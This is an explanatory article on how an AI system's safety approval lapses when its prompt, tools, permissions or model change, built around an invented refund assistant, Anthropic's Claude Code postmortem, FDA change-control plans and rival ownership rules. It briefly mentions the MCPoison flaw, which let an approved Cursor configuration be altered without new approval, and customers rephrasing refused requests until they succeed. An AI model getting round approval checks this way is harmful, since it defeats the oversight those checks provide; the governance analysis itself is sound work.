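# Who is accountable when an AI system's prompt or tools change after safety approval

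## What a safety gate approves and how a later change undoes it

At a safety gate, an AI system must pass set tests or reviews before an organisation releases it or gives it more access. The tests cover one configuration of model, instructions, tools and permissions. After release, a developer may rewrite a line of the instructions, a supplier may update a tool, or an administrator may widen a permission. Once the running system no longer matches the conditions of its approval, the approval has lapsed, even though it remains on record. If the system then causes harm, the organisation has to work out who should have noticed the change, who could have stopped it and who answers for the result.

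In an invented example, a retailer's assistant handles refund requests by chat, in about 2,000 conversations a day. It passed the retailer's safety gate with version 12 of its instructions and three tools, which let it find an order, refund up to $50 and email the customer. Real products have also gone wrong after prompt changes, including Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code and xAI's chatbot Grok.

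### The parts of an AI application

The assistant is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. On its own, the model could write a reply about a refund but could not pay one. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes four parts of an agent, a system that decides for itself which steps to take towards a goal: the model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails, a set of tools, and the environment in which the agent runs. Its example is an agent that files receipts from a business trip. Without tools, the agent can read a receipt but not submit it. The harness might include an instruction to flag anything over $100, and the agent can reach different data on a company laptop than on a personal phone. The agent's behaviour depends on all four parts together, so an attacker can exploit even a well-trained model through a badly configured harness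 or an overly permissive tool.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, divides an agent more finely, into eight components. Six parts matter most for the refund assistant:

| Part | What it is | In the refund assistant | A change that needs no software release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained program that writes replies and chooses tools | A model rented from a model provider, the company that trained it | Someone selects a newer model in the settings |
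| System prompt | Standing instructions from the operator that apply to every conversation | Version 12 | A developer edits a line |
| Tools | Functions or outside services that the model can call | Find an order, pay a refund, email the customer | A supplier replaces the code behind a tool |
| Permissions | Limits on what the model can reach or do through its tools | Refunds of up to $50 | An administrator raises the limit |
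| Filters | Automatic checks on what goes in and what comes out | A block on abusive messages and card numbers | An administrator loosens the block |
| Memory | Information from earlier conversations | Notes on each customer's past complaints | New notes pile up every day |

The application gives the model a definition of each tool, with its name, a description and an input format. When a refund seems due, the model writes a request with the tool's name, an order number and an amount. Ordinary software, not the model, checks the request and runs the tool's code. Many applications connect their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling tools. Programs called MCP servers offer the tools, and an outside company may run these servers.

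The payment software enforces the $50 limit, so the assistant cannot issue a $60 refund, however well a customer argues. The rule about which requests deserve a refund is only a sentence in the system prompt, and the model may misapply it. For higher-risk actions, IMDA recommends building limits into the system rather than relying on prompts. It also distinguishes an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how far it can decide how to act, given its instructions and the humans involved). At the retailer, one team controls the refund limit and another writes the prompt.

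### Changes that bypass the release process

In conventional software, colleagues inspect a programmer's changes and automated tests run before a new version is released. Much of what determines an AI application's behaviour can now change outside that process. AWS's *Configuration bundles*, documentation from Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes stored snapshots of system prompts, model identifiers and tool descriptions that an agent reads while it is running, so staff can alter how the agent responds without redeploying any code. In one of AWS's code examples, the new configuration applies from the next call to the model, with no restart. AWS's *AgentCore optimization* describes a service that drafts new system prompts and tool descriptions from records of the agent's past activity, so a person need not have written the change. The trade publication Techzine, in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore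 gets managed harness and CLI for AI agents*, notes that on Amazon's managed service even switching models or adding a tool is a configuration change.

OpenAI offered a similar arrangement, described in its *Prompt management in Playground*. An application could refer to a stored prompt by an identifier, which pointed to the latest published version unless the developer had fixed a particular one. Publishing a new version therefore changed any application that used the prompt without fixing a version. OpenAI's later *Migrate from prompt objects* gave 30 November 2026 as the scheduled shutdown date for stored prompts and told developers to put prompts in their source code, so that edits "go through the same review and release process as product logic".

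Amazon gives the opposite advice about where to keep prompts. AWS's scale of organisational maturity places prompts embedded in application code at the lowest level and prompts in a separate, versioned store one level up. The two companies share the same underlying concern, though. At Amazon's lowest level, teams put changes live without evaluating them and discover differences between their test and live configurations only after an incident. A version history lets staff see what changed and restore an earlier version, but it does not by itself require anyone to repeat the safety tests.

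### Claim, evidence and assumptions

A safety approval rests on assurance, which is justified confidence that a system has a stated safety property. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the usual way to set this out, called an assurance case. It consists of a claim that the system has some property, evidence from observations, measurements or experiments, and an argument that leads from the evidence to the claim. The argument holds only under assumptions about how and where the system will run. Bloomfield and Rushby regard identifying those assumptions as often among the hardest and most error-prone parts of systems engineering.

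For the refund assistant, the claim might be that it will very rarely pay out on a return that the order record does not confirm, and that no single mistake will cost more than $50. As evidence, suppose that the retailer's testers staged 250 conversations in which a customer asked for such a refund, and that the assistant wrongly paid once. These tests support the claim only if:

- the live assistant uses the same model and version 12 of the prompt;
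- the payment software goes on refusing larger sums;
- real customers behave roughly as the testers did;
- the order records are accurate.

The exact configuration and operating conditions to which the evidence applies are the approved baseline.

Tests alone justify less confidence than people tend to think, even if nothing changes. By Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb, a system that has run for some number of hours without failing has, without other information, only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Any such forecast also assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is why they list software updates among the things an assurance case has to address. Britto (2026) writes in *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development* that "assurance is never permanent."

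### How a later change breaks the link

In the simplest case, someone replaces what the testers examined. If the live assistant runs version 13 of the prompt, the 250 conversations are evidence about a different assistant. They may still be a good guide to the live one, but somebody has to argue that they are.

A replacement is harder to spot when the tool keeps its name. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, studied the gap between the tool definition a model works from and the code the host software later selects to carry out the request. If the code changes in between, an unchanged, correctly formed request can have a different security effect. In a comparison of six such calls, approving whole releases let all six go through, and three had public effects. Requiring the exact original code stopped all six, which was safe but left all the requested work undone.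 At the retailer, the equivalent would be a refund tool that used to issue store credit and now sends money to a bank card, even though the model's request looks the same.

An assumption can also become false while every part of the assistant stays the same. Suppose the warehouse used to mark an order "returned" after an employee had opened the parcel, but now does so as soon as the courier collects it. The assistant still follows version 12 exactly, but it now refunds customers who return empty boxes. Comparing the live configuration with the approved one would show no difference. Britto gives similar examples from software, such as a test that no longer represents how people use the system, or a proof that depends on an interface which someone later alters. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), harnesses also embody assumptions about what a model cannot do on its own,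 and these go stale as models become more capable.

Two changes that are each harmless alone can cause a failure together. Version 12 of the retailer's prompt tells the assistant to pass a case to staff if the order record does not confirm a return. Customers complain about the wait, so a developer edits the prompt to let the assistant take the customer's word, reasoning that no refund can exceed $50. Meanwhile the platform team, which runs the shared infrastructure for the retailer's AI applications, raises the limit to $500 so that the assistant can settle confirmed returns of more expensive goods, reasoning that doubtful cases go to staff anyway. Both teams are right about the system as it stood when they looked, but together their changes let the assistant refund up to $500 without a confirmed return.

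The daily loss is roughly the number of unconfirmed claims, times the chance that the assistant pays one, times the refund limit. Suppose four of the day's 2,000 conversations involve such a claim, and all four claims are dishonest and for the full amount. The chance of payment is 1 in 250 under version 12, as in the tests, but payment is almost certain under version 13.

| Expected loss per day | Limit of $50 | Limit of $500 |
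|---|---|---|
| Prompt version 12 | $0.80 | $8 |
| Prompt version 13 | $200 | $2,000 |

The developer accepted a loss of at most $200 a day in exchange for quicker service, and the platform team accepted $8. Nobody considered a loss of $2,000 a day, and the real figure could well be higher, because an assistant that pays $500 on request would soon attract more than four dishonest customers a day.

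AWS's *Prompt, agent, and model lifecycle management* describes a similar hypothetical scenario. An edit to the prompt of an internal support assistant accidentally removes the instruction to escalate unresolved problems, and a model upgrade changes how the assistant interprets "escalate". Support tickets then disappear, and nobody notices until users complain. Safety engineers knew this pattern long before language models existed. Bloomfield and Rushby call it a system failure, in which components that each work correctly interact in a way nobody anticipated. They consider the Three Mile Island nuclear accident at least partly an example.

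Testing each part separately is a poor defence. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, argue that agents often fail through the way planning, memory, tools and users combine, so evidence has to cover whole sequences of actions. Little research examines how long such evidence stays valid. Of the 262 papers they mapped, 105 dealt mainly with behaviour and only 14 with validity over time, though these counts do not measure the papers' quality. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that robust standards and automation for keeping a safety argument up to date with a changing AI system do not yet exist.

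### The people involved, and four kinds of responsibility

Several groups at the retailer are involved with the assistant. The developers write its prompt and connect its tools. The platform team runs the shared filters, tool connections and release pipelines. Security operations monitors live systems for threats and incidents and responds to them. The head of customer service, who is the product's business owner, wanted the assistant and decides what it is for. The risk function assesses the dangers and advises on controls, but does not build anything.

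Organisations divide these responsibilities differently. In IMDA's illustrative division, product teams both build and monitor an agent, and there is no separate platform team. In one of its case studies, on a report-drafting system at the professional services firm PwC Singapore, the "use case owner" is accountable for responsible use. A technical group called the AI Factory writes the prompts, configures the tools and monitors for model changes, while a technology risk team supports the assessment and advises on controls.

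When something goes wrong, people tend to ask who was "responsible", but the word has at least four meanings. One is doing a task, as when a team carries out testing or monitoring without necessarily answering for the whole result. The accountable owner answers for the result. This is the one named person who must say whether an approval still holds and who can withdraw it, even though they may never have worked on the prompt.

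Someone is at fault if they fell short of what they ought to have done, given what they knew and the rules they worked under. Engineers use the word "fault" without implying blame. For Bloomfield and Rushby, a fault is whatever causes a failure, whether a broken component or an oversight in the design. An engineer could therefore call the combination of version 13 and the $500 limit a fault before anyone had asked whether a person had been careless. Legal liability depends on statutes, contracts and courts, and it can fall on a company even when no employee did anything wrong.

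The answers can differ within a single incident. The platform team raised the retailer's refund limit, and the developer changed the prompt. If the head of customer service is the accountable owner, that person has to explain the losses even if they had never heard of either change. Whether the developer or the platform team was at fault depends partly on whether the retailer had ever told them to check with each other. The retailer may owe nothing to anyone outside if it has lost only its own money, but that would change if the assistant sent one customer's refund to another customer's card.

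## Recording what was approved and deciding which changes need a new review

Suppose the retailer's only record of the safety approval is a closed ticket marked "refund assistant approved". When the losses are discovered, nobody can tell from the ticket what the refund limit was at the time of approval, how the prompt read or what the testers assumed about the warehouse. The developer and the platform team can each claim that the approval covered their own change. To settle the dispute, the retailer needs a written baseline and a rule, agreed in advance, for which changes from it require new tests.

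### The approved baseline record

The people who run the gate should fill in the record on the day of the tests. They should copy it from the system the testers used, since design documents often describe a slightly different one. The steps are:

1. Freeze the test system, so that nobody edits it between the tests and the release.
2. Export every item in the table below as exact text or an exact version.
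3. Attach the test results, with the pass mark that the team set beforehand.
4. Write down each assumption, and beside it how somebody would notice that it had become false.
5. Release from the record, and compare the live system with it before the first customer arrives.

| Item | What the retailer writes down |
|---|---|
| Model | Provider, exact version, and settings such as how long the model reasons before it answers |
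| System prompt | The full text of version 12, including anything that software inserts into it |
| Tool definitions | Name, description and input format of all three tools |
| Tool code | Version of the code behind each tool |
| Permissions | The $50 limit, and which customer records the assistant can reach |
| Filters | The rules and thresholds for abusive messages and card numbers |
| Memory | What the assistant may store about a customer, and for how long |
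| Test results | Transcripts of the 250 staged conversations, including the one wrong payment |
| Assumptions | For example, that "returned" means an employee has opened the parcel |

The exact model version matters because a newer model can do worse under an old prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured how often newer versions of language models that judge the relevance of search results lost something their predecessors could do. Between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, the rate was 28.0% with one prompt and 11.5% with another. A team therefore cannot tell from a better model's general reputation how much it will lose by switching.

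The retailer may not be able to see the code of a supplier's tool. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes recording the source code of open tools and the public description of closed ones (name, version and input format). Recording only the description is weaker because a supplier can change the code without changing the description.

Sources disagree about whether an approval should cover an agent's memory. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) includes the state of the memory in what should be approved. Zhou leaves memories out, arguing that tools determine which actions are possible and seldom change, whereas memories and conversations change all the time. The refund assistant takes new notes every day, so an approval that covered the notes would lapse by the next morning. Recording the rules for what it may store is more workable, but accumulated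 notes can slowly alter the assistant's behaviour while the rules stay the same.

Test results also need to be recorded with the conditions under which they hold. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao suggests a machine-readable entry for each safety claim, with six fields: an identifier for the property, a plain description, the metric, the measured value, the evidence and the context in which the value holds. For the retailer, the metric would be the share of staged conversations that end in a wrong payment, and the value would be 1 in 250. The context would name the model, the prompt version, the $50 limit and the warehouse rule. Without the context, people tend to keep quoting "1 in 250" in slides and emails long after the system it described is gone.

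### Content hashes and the trouble with names

A content hash, or digest, is a short string of characters that software computes from the exact contents of a file. If someone changes a single comma, the string changes, and with a standard method such as SHA-256, creating a different file with the same string is impractical. The retailer stores the hash of version 12 with the approval. Before each release, software computes the hash of the prompt about to go live and compares the two.

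An approval that refers only to a name does not identify the exact text that was approved, because "refund prompt, production" means whatever text someone last saved under that name. In 2025 the security firm Check Point Research disclosed MCPoison, a flaw in the AI code editor Cursor that let someone change an approved configuration without a new approval. Tenable explains that this was possible because Cursor tied approval to the configuration's name and not its contents. A version number is safer than a name if nobody can overwrite the text saved under that number.

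Even a hash protects only the file it covers. In *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, Hossen (2026) examined 5,251 saved changes in 20 public software repositories, looking at both the file a reviewer would approve and the other files it draws on when it runs. Of the 542 changes that touched any of these files, 296 left the approved file alone, so a check of its hash would have missed them all. These were ordinary edits, not attacks. In one demonstration, Hossen cut the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero by changing a line in a settings file, and the hash of the approved policy file stayed the same. The share of missed changes may be lower elsewhere, because Hossen chose repositories where one file draws on others, and 203 of the 296 came from three of them.

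The retailer's prompt has this weakness if it contains a line such as "apply the returns policy" and software pastes in the policy from a separate file. The hash should therefore cover the complete standing text, including the policy but not any customer's details. To cover the whole baseline, software can hash each item, list the hashes in a fixed order and then hash the list. The final hash identifies the whole baseline, and the separate hashes show which item has changed.

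Deciding which files belong on the list is harder than computing the hashes. Hossen had two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, do both. They calculated the hash correctly in 61 of 62 records. But in 16 runs on the same cloud deployment, they chose five different sets of files, and two of the resulting records left out every file that defined the cloud resources. Hossen concludes that the list should come from something a checker can verify, such as the deployment tool's record of its inputs, and that an agent's list is only a proposal.

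Some designs enforce the match automatically. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes binding the hashes to an agent's credentials, so that any change to the configuration invalidates the credentials until someone authorises the agent again. Under this design, the retailer's payment software would have rejected version 13's first refund. It would also have rejected refunds from a version that only corrected a spelling, because a hash doesn't show how much a change matters.

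### Which changes reopen the review

The retailer can sort changes into three classes. A full review repeats the gate, so somebody reconsiders the claim, the tests and the assumptions. A regression test reruns tests that the assistant has already passed, to see whether it still passes them. A few changes need neither. A change should go to full review if it does any of the following:

- lets the assistant take a new action, such as changing a delivery address;
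- gives it a new kind of data, such as a customer's payment history;
- widens a permission;
- alters or removes a safety instruction;
- makes a recorded assumption about its surroundings false.

Any other change to the model's input or how the model runs should get a regression test. A change can skip testing only if it affects neither the model's input nor what the model can do.

| Change | Class | Reason |
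|---|---|---|
| New colour for the chat window | No test | The model never sees it |
| Instruction to use a friendlier greeting | Regression test | The model reads it, but it meets none of the criteria |
| Version 13: take the customer's word for a return | Full review | Alters a safety instruction |
| Refund limit raised from $50 to $500 | Full review | Widens a permission |
| Warehouse marks orders "returned" on collection | Full review | Breaks an assumption |

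A new model should also get a full review, because it may follow the same safety instructions differently. In Amazon's scenario, an upgraded model interpreted the word "escalate" in a new way. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (Zhou, 2026) also lists changes to the documents an assistant uses to look up answers as a reason for review. In regulated fields, such changes may even require the company to notify the regulator.

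Both of the retailer's changes meet the criteria, but two separate full reviews could still have missed the danger of combining them. The list of assumptions connects the two reviews. If the reviewer approves version 13 because no refund can exceed $50, the new approval lists that limit as an assumption. When the platform team later proposes raising the limit to $500, that contradicts a written assumption, and the reviewer has to consider the two changes together. This also works if the platform team's change comes first, provided the team has to write down its assumption that doubtful cases go to staff. If both proposals are open at once, the reviewer should test them together.

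Automatically combining separate scores would be a poor substitute. Zhao's framework includes rules for combining safety results. In one example, two models vote on an answer, and a cautious rule takes the lower of their two robustness scores. For the retailer's two changes, the lower score would still have been a pass.

In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) addresses broken assumptions such as the warehouse's by distinguishing between evidence that is valid and evidence that applies to present conditions. In one example, testers approve a trading agent for a certain range of market conditions. A severe disruption then takes the market outside that range, and the test results, though still accurate, no longer support letting the agent trade alone. The agent might then be limited to smaller positions, or to recommendations that a person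 has to approve. Shajari also separates changes that could affect an agent's authority from the smaller number that do affect it after someone re-evaluates the evidence, so a full review can leave the approval unchanged.

Small edits also add up. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes how prompts drift as developers fix one problem after another, with each edit harmless by itself. It recommends recording the reason for every edit and running the full set of tests before any prompt change goes live. Each new version should be compared with the approved baseline. If the retailer compares each version only with the one before it, it may reach version 20 through eight acceptable changes in a row without noticing how far the prompt has moved from the baseline.

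### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's experience in spring 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell which class an edit belongs to. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding tool to three separate changes. These harmed the quality of the coding work, not safety.

On March 4 Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort and much shorter waits for most tasks. Users soon reported that the tool seemed less intelligent. They could change the setting, but most kept the default. Anthropic reversed the decision on April 7.

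The March 26 change was meant to make conversations that had been idle for more than an hour quicker to resume, by clearing the model's earlier reasoning once. Because of a bug, the software cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session, so the model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users noticed that it forgot things and repeated itself. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff had all missed the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and staff took more than a week to find the cause. They fixed it on April 10.

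On April 16 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt to make its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, less wordy. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless the task required more detail. Staff had tested it internally for several weeks and found no regressions in the evaluations they ran. During the later investigation, staff removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

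The changes reached different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a general, patchy decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* points to evaluations that were too narrow and to staff using different builds of the product from the public. It also quotes a user who objected to unannounced prompt changes after Anthropic had published benchmark results obtained with an older prompt.

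Anthropic has since tightened its controls. It said it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and keep testing the effect of individual lines. It built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and told staff to confine changes meant for one model to that model. It will release any change that might reduce intelligence gradually, after a "soak period" of limited use and a wider set of tests. More staff will use the exact build that customers have.

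The criteria above would have called for a regression test of the length limit. It received one, so the class of review was right, but the test was too weak. The change in reasoning effort involved no edit to the prompt, which is why a baseline record has to include the model's settings.

### How many cases it takes to see a small regression

A drop of a few points can easily slip through a test that looks thorough. Suppose that version 12 handles 80% of test conversations correctly and a new version handles 77%. Testers commonly accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when two versions are equally good (the 5% level) and want an 80% chance of noticing a real difference of the given size (80% power). If each version gets its own separate set of conversations, the number needed for each is

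n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 2,940.

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. The divisor is the square of the gap, so a gap half as large needs about four times as many cases. With only 250 conversations for each version, the retailer would detect this drop about one time in eight.

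Comparing two versions works much better when both are given the same conversations. Some conversations are hard for any version and others are easy, and a paired comparison removes the effect of this shared difficulty. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that only the cases where the two versions disagree help show which is better. How many fewer conversations are needed depends on the correlation between the two versions' results, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

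| Test design | Conversations needed | Runs of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Separate conversations for each version | 2,940 per version | 5,880 |
| Same conversations, correlation 0.5 | 1,470 | 2,940 |
| Same conversations, correlation 0.8 | 590 | 1,180 |

In the last row, the two versions would disagree on only about 40 of the 590 conversations. The old version would be right in about 29 of these and the new one in about 11.

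These figures use the formula in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026). Kotawala also reports that, across 40 comparisons of published models, paired tests needed a median of 2.15 times fewer cases than unpaired tests. He warns against the common shortcut of scaling down the answer from an ordinary sample-size calculator to account for pairing, which gives about half the correct number with several popular tools. In one example, the tester would run 515 cases when 1,028 were necessary.

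A small test can miss a real regression even when both versions answer the same questions. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, a comparison on 900 shared questions could reliably detect only gaps of more than about 4 points. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates that its 60 tasks would have revealed a true 5-point improvement only about 7.9% of the time. A report of "no regressions" from a set that small is very weak evidence that nothing got worse. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises teams to work out what a test could detect before they run it.

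At the 5% significance level, about one in 20 evaluations will show a difference by chance even if nothing has changed, so a team that runs dozens should repeat any that shows a difference. Anthropic's postmortem doesn't give the number of cases or a margin of error for its 3% drop, although a drop on both models makes chance a less likely explanation. Developers may also adjust a prompt until it passes a familiar set of tests, without making it work better for real customers. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends a separate set of cases that developers never use for tuning.

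Ten staged conversations would have exposed the retailer's failure, because version 12 paid one unconfirmed claim in 250 and version 13 pays nearly all of them. Detecting a slow decline in quality takes thousands of cases, but running a few well-chosen ones is enough to catch the loss of a safety instruction.

### Changes approved in advance

A reviewer can approve predictable changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that use AI. Normally a manufacturer has to make a new submission before a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a December 2022 law, the manufacturer can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new submission.

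The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides such a plan into three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes and the performance each must reach. The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will develop, test and release the changes, with pass marks fixed in advance. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks and explains how the tests address the risks. The August 2025 version keeps the same three parts.

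If a change is too minor to need a submission even without a plan, the manufacturer documents it. If the plan covers the change, the manufacturer follows the protocol and documents the result. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new submission, and so will a planned change that fails its tests or departs from the protocol. The guidance is not binding, but the authorised plan has legal force. A manufacturer that deviates from the plan generally puts the device in breach of federal law, and the FDA can seize the product or go to court. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) also stress that the exemption from a new submission covers only changes that follow the plan.

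The FDA also prevents a series of permitted changes from gradually becoming the standard for new devices. Many new devices reach the US market through a comparison with an older one. If the older device has a change plan, the new device's manufacturer must compare it with the version that the FDA cleared, before any changes under the plan.

The retailer can use the same structure, although no regulator has to authorise its plan. In the description, it might allow developers to change the assistant's greeting, tone and reply length. In the protocol, it might require them to rerun the 250 staged conversations with no more than one wrong payment, along with a broader set that tests the quality of service. In the impact assessment, it might note that a shorter reply could leave out the reason for a refusal, so the tests must include customers who ask why. The plan would apply only while the limit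 stayed at $50 and doubtful cases went to staff, and it would not cover version 13 or the $500 limit.

How well advance approval works depends largely on how precisely the retailer describes the allowed changes. A plan that allowed "minor wording improvements" might have let version 13 through, since the developer saw it as an improvement in service. Advance approval is also limited by the quality of the tests in the protocol. A plan for Claude Code that allowed changes to reply length would have covered the April 16 line, which passed the tests Anthropic had at the time.

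### Whether reviews stop useful work

Developers who edit a prompt several times a week may see recording and reviewing changes as an obstacle. Zhao calls a years-long certification process untenable for software that changes weekly or daily. Britto warns that checking will become the bottleneck if AI speeds up only the writing of software. Delay can also be dangerous. If the assistant has started sending one customer's address to another, every hour a correction waits for review exposes more people.

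How often reviews reopen depends largely on how closely the baseline matches what the system uses. In Hossen's repositories, an approval tied to every file in the project would have lapsed with each of the 5,251 changes. An approval tied only to the files that the approved task uses would have lapsed with 542, about one in ten. That rate varied widely between groups of projects, from 20 of 1,034 changes to 131 of 277, so a team should measure its own before deciding that reviews are too much work.

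A new review doesn't have to repeat every test. Britto argues that after each change, the team should be able to see which evidence is out of date and which it can reuse. If the retailer rewrites its confirmation email template, the team doesn't need to retest that the payment software refuses a $60 refund. People still make most of these decisions, and Britto presents automating them as a research agenda.

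Records of past conversations can further reduce the testing a change needs. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied stricter "gates" that block an agent's riskier steps. Their method replays each logged task under the new rule. If the rule would have changed nothing, the log already shows the outcome. If it would have ended the task, the organisation only has to decide how bad it is for a task to be stopped. Cases where the agent may try again after a refusal are harder, because the log contains no such attempt. In their experiment, a log of 7,200 tasks was not enough to decide whether to adopt either of two such gates. Rerunning only the blocked tasks from saved copies of the system led to the same decisions as a live test and took half as many calls to the agent. The method assumes that nothing else has changed since the tasks were logged, and the experiment took place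 in a test environment.

That result also matters for safety fixes, because it shows that a stricter rule can have effects that nobody can predict from past behaviour. For example, a customer whose refund the assistant refuses may rephrase the request until it goes through. Even so, some fixes can safely go live before testing. In Shajari's design, which has so far been tested only in simulated trading, authority can shrink as soon as the evidence weakens but grows back only on new evidence. For the retailer, this would mean that anyone on duty may lower the refund limit, switch off a tool or restore version 12 at once, provided the rest of the baseline still matches. Anthropic similarly removed the length limit immediately after one bad result.

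The fast route should be open only to changes that restrict the assistant in every respect. Shajari points out that some changes narrow one permission and widen another, so neither version is strictly more restrictive. If a developer cuts the limit to $30 but lets the assistant pay without an order number, the change needs a full review, even if the developer calls it a safety fix. A new safety instruction in the prompt may interfere with the other instructions, so the retailer could let it go live after a short regression test and have it expire after two days unless somebody completes the review.

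## Dividing ownership between developers, platform teams and security operations

Version 13 of the refund assistant's prompt and the $500 limit both needed a full review. But a rule about which changes need review has no effect unless somebody is responsible for noticing each change, sending it to a reviewer and keeping it out of the live system until the review is done. At the retailer, the developer thought the platform team was responsible for the limit, the platform team thought the developer was responsible for the prompt, and security operations had not heard of either change. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of research on AI governance, recommends assigning accountability before deployment instead of working it out after an incident. An organisation could use any of four rules to do this.

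### Four rival rules

Under the change-maker rule, whoever makes a change owns the result. The developer who wrote version 13 knew what the edit was for and could have tested it more easily than anyone else. Developers who expect to explain any losses also have a strong reason to test. Version history shows who made each change, which limits later disputes. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a similar rule in the terms of service of AI coding assistants, under which developers own what the assistant produces and have to verify it. It argues that this rule made sense when the tool was a sophisticated autocomplete, but fits less well now that agents plan and deploy changes themselves. A developer who accepts a prompt drafted by Amazon's optimisation service has made the decision but may not know why each line is there.

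The platform rule makes the platform team the owner because it controls the route into production. The team can block any release that lacks a test result, even when the developer is in a hurry, and it sees changes from many teams. IBM (2026) surveyed 2,000 technology executives and reports 25% fewer incidents in organisations that build control into their AI systems instead of relying on manual governance. This supports the rule only modestly, because IBM sells cloud and AI systems, and well-run organisations may have fewer incidents for other reasons. A platform team can confirm that developers ran the 250 staged conversations, but it may not be able to judge whether the assistant should take a customer's word.

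Under the layer rule, each team owns the part it runs. At the retailer, the developers would own the prompt, the platform team the refund limit and filters, and security operations the access rights and alerts. Each part would then be controlled by the team that knows it best. Cloud computing divides responsibility in the same way. The provider secures the cloud and the customer secures what it puts there, as the analysts Dave Vellante and Krista Case explain in *Beyond shared responsibility* (SiliconANGLE, 2026). *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, reports support for a related principle between companies. Many commenters wanted responsibility to follow each company's role, because knowledge and control shift as a system moves from its developer to its users.

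Vellante and Case doubt that layers are enough for agents, whose actions depend on a chain of models, platforms and partners. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) examines security incidents with agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It similarly argues that an AI laboratory cannot leave security to the team that runs the sandbox, the isolated test environment, if the tests also rely on shared identity, cloud and monitoring systems.

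Under the single-owner rule, one owner answers for the approval, whoever made the change. That owner has to consider the whole system, and anyone who notices a problem knows whom to call. In *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026), the analyst firm Forrester advises companies to give every agent a named owner who manages its lifecycle. The owner does not need to do the technical work. In *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025), a study of product teams that use AI to write software, many participants tied ownership to setting the goals and constraints rather than carrying out the work. By that standard, the head of customer service is a suitable owner for the refund assistant.

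### Testing the rules on hard cases

The retailer's two harmless changes are a hard case for all four rules. The expected loss rose from $0.80 a day at approval to $2,000 a day after both changes, an increase of $1,999.20. Version 13 alone would have added $199.20, and the higher limit alone $7.20. If each team answers only for what its change would have added alone, no team answers for about 90% of the increase. If each team instead answers for everything that would not have happened without its change, the developer answers for $1,992 a day and the platform team for $1,800, a total of almost twice the increase. No simple sum divides the loss fairly, because most of it comes from the two changes combined.

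The philosophers Braham and van Hees use the term "responsibility void" for cases where several people's actions combine to produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. They call responsibility fragmented when people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. The change-maker and layer rules at best fragment responsibility, with the developer answering for payments on unconfirmed claims and the platform team for the size of those payments. The platform rule does somewhat better because both changes pass through one team, but that team made one of them and would be checking its own work. Under the single-owner rule, the head of customer service has to consider the combined effect, provided somebody reports both changes.

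Emergencies raise a different problem, because one team can change a control that another team relies on. Suppose that on a Friday night the courier starts using 16-digit parcel numbers, which the assistant's filter mistakes for card numbers. Customers cannot send their parcel numbers, so refunds stop. The platform engineer on call loosens the filter, and real card numbers begin to collect in the assistant's memory, which the developers had assumed would contain none.

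Under the change-maker rule, an engineer who was trying to restore the service takes the blame, and the next engineer may prefer to do nothing. The platform and layer rules work well at first, because someone on the platform team is awake and understands the filter. But whether to risk exposing card numbers so that refunds can continue over a weekend is a business decision. The single owner could make it but is probably asleep, so the owner needs a deputy on call. Loosening a filter does not qualify for the fast route for safety fixes, so the engineer should pause the assistant and pass its chats to staff. The deputy can then allow a looser filter for up to 24 hours, after a short test with sample card numbers.

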